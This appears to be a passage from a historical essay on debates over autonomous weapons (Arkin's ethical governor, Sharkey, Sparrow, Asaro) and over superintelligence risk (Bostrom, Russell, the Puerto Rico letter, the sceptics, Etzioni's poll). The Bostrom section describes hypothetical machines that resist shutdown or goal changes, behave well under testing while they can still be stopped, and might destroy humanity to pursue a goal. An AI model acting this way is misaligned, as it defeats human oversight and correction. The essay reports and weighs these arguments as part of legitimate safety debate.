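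Arkin was convinced that robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives. He argued that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It would not act out of anger or revenge. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it need not share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin thought had contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and they might behave better if they knew it was monitoring them.

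Sharkey replied that a machine without anger also has no sympathy or remorse, and that the Army would do better to spend the money on training and supervising its troops. Both men cited the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Other historians have sharply criticised his methods. Arkin used the figure to show how hard it is to turn people into effective fighters, while Sharkey used it to show a reluctance to kill that distance weakens and a robot wouldn't have. Emotions cause some atrocities and prevent others, but the evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger, because researchers can count only the atrocities that happened.

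The two gave keynote talks at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, in February 2008. New Scientist previewed the conference in an article that CounterVortex reposted as *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*. It included both Sharkey's warning and the view that robot soldiers might be more ethical than human ones. After that, reporters could usually quote a roboticist on each side.

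### How the ethical governor was meant to work

Arkin also tried to build what he was describing. From 2006 the US Army Research Office paid his laboratory to develop an "artificial conscience" for armed robots. Its central part was the ethical governor, which he named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the weapons, so that no attack can go ahead without passing through it. It works in this order:

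1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. The perception system labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty to the label. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds its fire and may look for more evidence.
3. The governor turns the available information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
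4. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war, and changing those takes special permission from two people. Others come from the orders for the particular mission. A single violation stops the attack.
5. It checks whether any order requires an attack on this kind of target. If none does, the robot doesn't fire, even though no rule forbids it.
6. It searches through the robot's weapons and the positions from which it could release them, looking for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. If even the best option would do more harm than the target's importance allows, the governor blocks the attack.
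7. It lets the attack proceed or suppresses it, and in the second case tells the operator which rule was responsible.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software always tried to attack any enemy it identified. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside the kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor stopped the attack. In another test an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building. It then found one that spared both and allowed the attack, though the people in the taxi might die.

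In the taxi scenario, the governor's moral judgements came from a table its programmers had drawn up. The table set out five levels of military importance and the amount of collateral damage acceptable at each. The convoy was at level two, which permitted a low amount. The team described the table's values as purely hypothetical, but a working version would need real ones, and somebody would have to decide in advance how many taxi passengers could acceptably be killed to destroy a convoy. In Sharkey's terms, the software solved only the easy problem of proportionality, because people had already answered the hard one when they filled in the table.

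This could be an advantage, because officers and lawyers would have time to argue about the table before every robot followed it. But they would be ruling on situations they had never seen, and the commander on the spot often knows something that the table leaves out.

### The perception problem

Critics concentrated on the second step. The governor receives the label "combatant" from another system and applies its rules correctly even if the label is wrong. In the simulations, the drone identified its targets without trouble. Sharkey therefore called the governor a "back-end system" that relied entirely on technology other people had yet to invent. He argued that Arkin had written about distinguishing combatants from civilians but was not doing research on it.

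The certainty threshold offers limited protection against mistakes. If the operators set it at 95 per cent and the perception system's certainty estimates are accurate, up to one approved target in twenty will still be a mistake. If the estimates are too high, perhaps because the system has never encountered a shepherd who carries a rifle to protect his flock, the error rate could be much higher. None of the later steps would catch these errors, because they all use the label without checking it.

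Arkin acknowledged that "daunting problems" remained, including how to build software that could tell combatants from noncombatants better than people do, and said it was too early to know whether the venture would succeed. He and Sharkey largely agreed about what robots could do at the time. Arkin thought that better sensors would give robots the abilities they lacked and that researchers should have the rules ready. Sharkey worried about what armies would do in the meantime. He expected them to deploy robots without an artificial conscience while their public relations staff used the promise of one to calm opposition.

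This is also why Sharkey cared so much about vocabulary. Arkin had proposed giving the robot "guilt", a number that rises whenever someone reports that the robot has broken a rule. Above a set limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested that calling it a "weapons disabler" would mislead nobody. A politician who hears that a robot can feel guilt may conclude that it can be trusted with a decision. Some of Sharkey's criticism went too far. He wrote that the system had no inference engine, but the prototype used a logic interpreter to apply its rules. Elsewhere he conceded that adding safety constraints to armed robots could reduce civilian casualties, and said that Arkin's work would be easier to understand if Arkin described it that way.

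The Army's plans for the governor remained unclear. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Pentagon intended to use it, Arkin said that researchers get "little or no feedback" after they hand in a finished project, although officials were still talking to him.

### Who would be to blame

A few months before Sharkey's article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised an objection that better perception would not answer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person had done this, a court would try them for a war crime.

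Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they neither intended nor could foresee. Holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer is the usual choice, since officers answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision the officer didn't make. The machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that would make people sorry if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubted that any machine would ever meet that condition. If one did, it would count as a person, and sending it to war would again risk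 a person's life, which robots were supposed to avoid.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Commanders don't fully control child soldiers, who make real decisions in battle but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it, and that fighting without this treats the enemy like vermin. He concluded that an army using autonomous weapons would wrong either the victims, by holding nobody responsible, or the commanding officer, by holding the wrong person responsible.

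The argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. *Robots and respect* points out that the word can describe any weapon that does something significant without direct human oversight, or it can mean a moral agent with free will. Sparrow agreed that existing weapons were similar enough to artillery for the commander to take the blame. His responsibility gap arises only with a machine that is much more independent but still not a person. Armies have little reason to want a weapon whose choices they can't predict, and an officer who knowingly releases one seems blameworthy for that decision.

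The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, replied instead that trying individuals is only one way of getting armies to obey the law, and that insisting on it could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Reason's *Killer Robots* reports two further answers. Duncan Hollis argued that states already answer for war crimes by their forces and could answer for their robots in the same way, and Peter Margulies argued that the law could hold commanders responsible for what the weapons do. These proposals would give victims someone to sue or prosecute, but they don't remove the unfairness to the officer that troubled Sparrow, unless the officer has accepted the risk beforehand. Arkin's laboratory was working on something close to such acceptance. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype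 that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission, and the governor would not permit an attack until someone had accepted that responsibility.

### Asaro and human judgement

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had also worked on neural networks and robot vision, wanted an argument for a ban that advances in engineering could not make obsolete. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) based it on human rights and the laws of war. Those laws require people to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and decide what is militarily necessary. *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* explains that, in his view, all three tasks implicitly require human judgement. He argued that states and soldiers therefore have a duty not to delegate the start of lethal force to a machine. Kahn (2022) quotes his conclusion that "we cannot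 accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

The appeal to dignity spread more widely than the legal argument. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites similar reasoning from Human Rights Watch, the UN investigator Christof Heyns, and some of the states that discuss weapons at the UN. Human Rights Watch has also argued that the algorithms in such weapons reduce people to data points.

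One weakness is that the drafters of the laws of war assumed human judgement because they had nothing else, which doesn't show that they meant to require it. In a 2018 article on killer robots and human dignity, Amanda Sharkey criticised the moral version because other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity. A person killed in an artillery barrage, for example, receives no individual consideration either. She advised campaigners to combine several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous.

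Combining these arguments creates a problem, however. If robots one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, Noel Sharkey's first objection will no longer apply, and Asaro's supporters will have to say whether they would still ban a weapon that saves civilian lives. Asaro's reasoning commits him to supporting the ban even then, but someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they are inaccurate would have to stop opposing them.

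### What roboticists told Arkin

Arkin's Army contract also paid for what he and his student Lilia Moshkina believed was the first formal survey on the subject, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007). They advertised it in the newsletter and magazine of a robotics society, at robotics conferences, in newsgroups and on Arkin's home page. Articles in The Economist and Der Spiegel brought in other people. They also wrote directly to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 replied. When the survey closed in October 2007, they had 517 responses, 430 of them complete enough to use. Of the usable responses, 234 came from people who said they had experience of robotics research.

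The survey asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to kill. The conference paper Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, gives the roboticists' average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree that its use is acceptable) to 5 (strongly disagree):

| | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
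|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in six military roles | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Acceptable for it to take human life | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The roboticists' average in the first row is slightly on the favourable side of 3, the neutral score, but it covers six roles, including reconnaissance and guard duty, in which a robot may never fire a shot. When the question was about killing, the average was on the unfavourable side. Among all 430 respondents, 56 per cent disagreed that an autonomous robot should take human life.

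This opposition is more striking because respondents were told to assume that the robot followed the same rules of engagement as a soldier, or killed in a manner consistent with the laws of war, which set aside Sharkey's main objection. Two-thirds of the roboticists also thought that military robots would make wars easier to start, while 5 per cent thought they would make them harder to start. Asked who would be responsible if an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 79 per cent gave much of the blame to senior officers, 71 per cent to the designer and 40 per cent to the robot itself. The people who might build such a robot therefore had no obvious answer to Sparrow's puzzle.

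Nobody knows how well these figures represent roboticists in general. Respondents had to ask for a link, so those with strong feelings were probably more likely to take part. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged that the participants had selected themselves, but thought this affected the roboticist sample least, because they had advertised so widely in that field. Their response rate of 82 per cent covers only people who had already requested an invitation. Of those who gave incomplete answers, 43 per cent stopped at the questions about where soldiers and robots would be acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin attributed this to discomfort with the subject, which would mean that the survey lost some of the people who disliked the idea most.

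The survey's funding is another reason to treat its results with care. The Army was paying Arkin to design armed robots that people might accept, and he was also measuring whether they would accept them. Some opponents may have refused to take part, but others were keen to be heard. *No Evil Robots*, a web page on which a robotics researcher urged colleagues not to build such machines, linked to the survey. Deliberate slanting is unlikely, because the questions and sampling methods were public and the results were awkward for the project. The survey's assumption that the robots would act lawfully is harder to excuse, because that was the point in dispute.

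### From argument to campaign

In September 2009 the roboticist Sharkey invited a small group to Sheffield for two days. *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots* (Fleming, 2009) reported that he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control there with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the bioethicist Sparrow and the philosopher Asaro. A year later the committee held an expert workshop in Berlin, where most participants approved a statement calling for a ban on developing armed autonomous robots. The statement also asked for limits on remote-controlled drones, for instance when governments use them for targeted killings in countries that are not at war. The request for drone limits went further than Sharkey had in 2007, when he treated drones as ordinary air power.

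The technology site The Register covered the workshop under the headline *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010). It had been making fun of Sharkey for years. When he warned that terrorists could build a simple robot weapon for £250, the writer of The Register's *AI prof* responded "Flee, oh flee for your lives" and wondered whether professors and journalists were feeding each other headlines. Both pieces mentioned that he belonged to Equity, the actors' union. Sharkey did court attention, and the little girl with the ice cream appeared in article after article. But like his mockers, he objected to science-fiction ideas about AI. He told Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction", and that the danger came from dumb machines rather than Terminators.

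Beneath its jokes, The Register suggested that if the professors got their way, people would go back to killing each other with weapons under full human control, as they had at Dresden and in the fire raids on Tokyo. Arkin was making the same point more politely. John Keller had used his military electronics blog to attack Sharkey's London talk, but after Sharkey sent him a long reply, he wrote a friendlier second post, *Another view* (Keller, 2008), whose full title called for people to consider "the human dimension".

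A more serious sceptic, the missile expert Dennis Gormley, told Scientific American that air forces resist technology that makes pilots look obsolete, and that turning a kit aircraft into a drone with a large bomb was beyond any terrorist group. Sharkey had been thinking of smaller and cheaper machines, and he was right about those. By 2017 Islamic State fighters in Iraq were dropping grenades from shop-bought drones, although people were still steering them.

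For several years the committee had little effect on governments. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report (49 pages, according to The National's *Robot wars*) that made the case against autonomous weapons to a much larger audience. That December, in the Guardian article *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, Sharkey (2012) complained that governments had still not begun to discuss the matter five years after his first article. His model for what to do next was the coalitions of charities and campaign groups that had won treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, but Sharkey believed there had been little substantial use of the weapons since.

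The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it, and Sharkey's committee was one of the founding members. The campaign demanded a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The article *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes how the campaign's emphasis later shifted towards meaningful human control, the demand that a person understand, decide on and answer for each use of force.

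By October 2013, opposition had spread well beyond the committee's four founders. That month the committee published a call for a ban signed by 272 experts in computing, AI, robotics and related fields from 37 countries. The signers first said they doubted that robots would be able to identify targets accurately or judge proportionality in the foreseeable future. They added that people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines. Engineers who shared only Sharkey's doubts about perception could therefore sign alongside followers of Asaro.

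Arkin did not join them. He still thought a ban might lead to civilian deaths by stopping research that could prevent them. But in 2013 he backed a moratorium under which no country would deploy such weapons until they could meet the standards of international law. Sharkey had proposed a ban on almost the same terms in early 2008, which would last until robots could comply with the rules that protect civilians.

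## The dispute over superintelligence, 2014–2017

While campaigners pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, newspapers again took up the older question of whether people could lose control of very intelligent machines. In 2009 the AAAI panel had thought the public mainly needed reassurance about this. From 2014 some leading AI researchers raised the concern themselves, and by early 2017 they had held two conferences on it and thousands of people had signed their statements. Several of the field's best-known figures still thought the issue was a distraction.

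Deep learning had convinced researchers such as Selman that progress was speeding up, but fast progress doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous. In July 2014, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine could be a threat without being malicious. Many people assumed that only a malicious machine, like those in films, could be a threat.

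### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had worked out the core of the argument in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Because that skill can serve any end, a machine with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis. His examples included machines that want only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or to calculate the digits of pi. He thought engineers would find such a machine easier to build than one with human values.

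Bostrom argued that a machine could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand moral truths and act on them. This was his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise that its goal was stupid, or would work out what is morally right and do it. He could give this answer without denying that there are moral truths.

He expected machines with very different goals to take some of the same intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any final goal. He called this idea instrumental convergence. The pi machine will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also calculate more digits if it still has the same goal next year, so it has a reason to keep people from changing that goal. Better reasoning,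 better technology and more resources would help it too. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources a machine uses. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

This matters most if the machine is powerful enough to get its way. The pi machine would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it expected to produce more by destroying humanity, it would do that instead. Good behaviour in tests would therefore prove little, because a machine with a harmful goal would also have reason to behave well while people could still stop it. In the book, Bostrom added that the first superintelligence might improve so quickly, through something like Good's intelligence explosion, that nobody could catch up with it.

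The argument is conditional, and each step can be questioned. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which machines are possible, and Bostrom acknowledged that it does not show how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence*, pointed out that Bostrom supposes a machine could have final goals that are stable and override everything else. Instrumental convergence applies only to a machine whose goals extend into the future. A program that labels photographs, for example, gains nothing from still existing next year. Bostrom also allowed that a machine with equally strong rivals might have quite different reasons for action, which he said nobody yet understood well. Someone could therefore accept his reasoning and still expect no danger if they doubted that anyone would build the kind of machine he described.

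### Hawking's article and Russell's case

Two months before the book came out, The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They introduced the subject through a new Johnny Depp film and wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

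They compared the field's attitude to being told by a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and replying "OK, call us when you get here". The comparison makes the neglect look absurd, but it assumes that the aliens have announced a date, and the article had much weaker evidence that superintelligence was coming. They noted that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, which shows that such a machine is possible but not when anyone will build one.

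They also complained that few people did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes. Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell advised one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Tegmark had also co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The three had an interest in promoting the institutes, though people often advise an organisation because they already agree with it.

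Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, and his colleagues found him harder to dismiss than a physicist. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, about 1,200 universities used the textbook he had written with Peter Norvig. He complained that the field had assumed for fifty years that more intelligence is always better. He thought that if AI was likely to succeed, and unconstrained success would bring both huge benefits and huge risks, researchers should ask what they could do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks.

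Russell's technical argument concerned optimisation, the search for the action that scores best on some objective. In a comment on the website Edge in November 2014, he argued that a system whose results depend on *n* quantities, but whose objective includes only *k* of them, will often push the others to extremes, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. For example, a heating controller told only to minimise the fuel bill will turn the heating off. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a machine that does exactly what they asked may produce a terrible result.

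Sometimes the objective measures the wrong thing. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) uses an example from Russell's textbook, in which the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. The owner should have asked for a clean floor, because a robot that can empty its own container will keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

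Neither machine is malicious, and making either one more intelligent would not help, since a better optimiser finds more extreme solutions. Wiener had made much the same point in 1960 with his bottle factory. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two supporters of safety research similarly explained that they feared a machine would kill people as a side effect of something else, and did not expect it to "wake up" and want to kill them.

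In ordinary engineering, however, people notice that the house is cold and fix the controller. Russell's argument for catastrophe therefore depended on a machine that either acts too fast or too widely for people to correct, or resists correction for the reasons Bostrom gave.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought the two camps together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. About 80 people attended, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Selman among the organisers, along with Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Participants heard talks on jobs, law and the route to human-level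 AI, and had two hours free each afternoon for discussions on the beach.

On the Sunday, they spent three hours on the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk gave the talks. The discussants included Vernor Vinge, whom the AAAI had left off its panel in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had warned about superintelligence for more than a decade, with little response from academics.

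The open letter that came out of the meeting, reprinted in AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was short and optimistic. The signers said that AI was progressing steadily and might help eradicate disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, which they summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, or ask anyone to stop or slow down.

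The longer document attached to the letter was more specific. It listed questions about unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, and then four technical problems:

- **Verification:** how to prove that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't do something unwanted anyway, as the vacuum cleaner did.
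- **Security:** how to keep outsiders from manipulating it.
- **Control:** how people can correct it once it is running.

All four came up again in a section on the long term. There Russell and his co-authors proposed work on "corrigible" systems, which would not try to avoid being shut down or repurposed, and on systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. They also suggested containers for AI systems, an old idea of Drexler's, in case researchers failed to solve the problems of validity and control.

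To justify this work, Russell and colleagues needed only to show that human-level AI had a non-negligible chance of arriving in the foreseeable future. They pointed out that people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about his own field, but people remember spectacular mistakes like his and forget the many doubts that turned out to be justified. The insurance comparison is also incomplete, because a householder knows what the policy will pay, whereas research on a machine that nobody has designed might turn out to be useless.

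The mild wording drew wide support. The early signers included Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning, and Oren Etzioni, who soon became a prominent critic of the alarm. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AI Magazine went to press, and the total later passed 8,000. The signers disagreed so widely about the danger that their signatures don't show how many feared superintelligence, but the signatures are good evidence that many researchers considered safety a proper subject of research.

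Journalists often reported the letter as a warning. Wired's headline was "AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark objected to people calling their research agenda "anti-AI".

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research a few days after the letter came out, and that summer the institute announced grants to 37 projects. The money probably did as much as the letter to make the subject respectable, because a young researcher could now get a grant to work on it and cite a statement signed by the president of AAAI.

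### The sceptics' case

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel who had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day overcrowd Mars, but he saw nothing useful to do about it before anyone had landed there. Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

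Ng's joke implies both that the danger is distant and that safety work done too early might address the wrong design. The second argument is stronger. Engineers make a technology safe by studying how it fails, and in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like. Supporters of early safety work could reply that some problems already existed in simple forms, such as objectives that leave something out, and that solutions to these would carry over. Researchers could test that claim only as systems became more capable.

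Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought people were misjudging the recent advances. In a November 2014 essay, he called AI a tool, not a threat, and said it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. In an October 2017 essay, he wrote that people confuse performance with competence. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing frisbee also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat it. A program could caption the photograph correctly without any of this knowledge. Brooks was right about the captioning programs of the time, but within a few years language models could answer his questions easily.

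Brooks had another argument, which doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. He objected that people who fear superintelligence imagine it arriving in a world otherwise the same as today's. He argued that people would first live with many slightly less intelligent and less dangerous machines, and would change both the machines and the world as they went along. This is a good answer to fears of a sudden takeover, but it works less well if companies are competing to release new machines before they understand the previous ones.

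LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued in 2016 that people were projecting human nature onto machines. Evolution made people violent when threatened and greedy for resources because this helped them survive. A machine would have no such drives unless someone built them in, and he saw no reason why anyone would. Bostrom could agree, because his pi machine has no such drives either and would acquire resources only to calculate more digits. To answer Bostrom, LeCun has to argue that engineers can write objectives that make a machine behave acceptably, and will notice their mistakes in time. LeCun and Russell therefore disagreed mainly about how hard that would be.

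Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that he tested the idea against Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and against NP-completeness. Many planning and scheduling problems are NP-complete or harder, and every known exact method for solving them can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a method needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a problem with *n* parts, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. A machine that made itself much faster might thus become only slightly better at such problems. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence could grow without limit, but a machine could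 still far surpass people by finding better approximations, since people can't solve large problems of this kind exactly either.

### Dietterich and Horvitz's middle position

Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz had signed the Puerto Rico letter, and both thought the public was worrying about the wrong things. They first responded in a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), published in late January during AAAI's annual conference. They wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science. In March, Stauth (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that Dietterich welcomed Musk's money but considered mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks the most realistic dangers.

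By October, when they published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they had dropped the remark about science fiction. They still doubted an intelligence explosion, which they said ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning, though they allowed that a machine redesigning itself might make "significant jumps". They wanted researchers to keep studying every way in which people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off. But they thought five nearer problems were more important:

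1. Programmers make errors, and nobody yet knew how to guarantee the behaviour of software that had learned from data.
2. Attackers could tamper with an AI system, for example by changing the data it learns from.
3. A system may follow an instruction too literally, like the enchanted broom in the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 miles an hour.
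4. People may take over from a machine without knowing what is going on, the handover problem that the 2009 panel had already studied.
5. Automation may widen the gap between rich and poor.

The third problem is the one Russell had described. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on it, and proposed that AI systems should work out what people intend and ask when they are unsure. They also pointed out that a system controlling weapons or financial markets could do great harm without being very intelligent.

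In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that the sceptics and the believers wanted the same things in a different order. Both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. He was right about most of the researchers he quoted. But Ng and Dietterich cared about how much money and attention the problem deserved compared with more immediate ones, which the joke leaves out.

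### The One Hundred Year Study's first report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the Stanford project that succeeded the 2009 panel, appoints a new group of experts about every five years. In his founding memo, Horvitz included loss of control among 18 topics and asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise and what research would reduce the risk. He thought researchers should deal with people's anxieties even if they were unwarranted.

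The first group of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The group's 17 members, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, included Brooks and Etzioni. The committee overseeing them had asked about life in a typical North American city in 2030, which left out warfare and most of Horvitz's questions about superintelligence. The members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", explaining that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to in the near future. This was a direct reply to Bostrom, whose argument needs a machine with long-range goals.

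The members also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", a much bolder claim for which they gave no argument in their summary. They worried that fear of AI would do harm by slowing its development or driving it underground, where safety research would be harder.

Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explained that the group had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. That helps produce a sober report, but it means the report can't count as independent evidence against the pessimists. Grosz and Stone added that the group had worked on a compressed schedule, because public interest in AI was growing faster than anyone had planned for, and that its membership was less diverse than they would have liked.

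Ten years later, the report's forecasts look too optimistic about self-driving transport and too cautious about general methods. The panel expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, but most people still drive themselves. The panel also wrote that each application of AI needs years of specialised research, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone still called a general-purpose AI "science fiction". Companies now use the same language model to write software, translate documents and tutor children. They also sell AI agents that work towards a goal for hours without supervision, though people still set the goal.

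### Etzioni's poll

In the same month as the Stanford report, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had been irritated by news coverage of Bostrom, who cited surveys of researchers as evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, and had decided to ask people more eminent than those surveyed.

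In March 2016 AAAI emailed an anonymous questionnaire for Etzioni to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

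| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was annoyed to be counted among the people who weren't worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents for a date, not about a threat, and had treated a distant date as a lack of concern. By that logic, they argued, people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom had written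 in the book that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right that whether to start work now depends on how long the work will take as well as on how long people have, and this is the most important point in the exchange. The two writers for the World Economic Forum had made the same argument in 2014. They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. A sceptic can still answer, like Ng, that early work will be wasted, but Etzioni's poll contained no question about whether early research would be useful.

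Parts of Dafoe and Russell's reply went too far in the other direction. They suggested that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. But the fellows had been asked when "we will achieve" it and had no option for "perhaps" or "I don't know", so someone who thought it might take a thousand years, if it ever happened, had to choose between "more than 25 years" and "never". Dafoe and Russell also cited Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But only 29 of the 100 had replied, a lower response rate than in Etzioni's survey, and an outcome can be bad on balance without anything like extinction.

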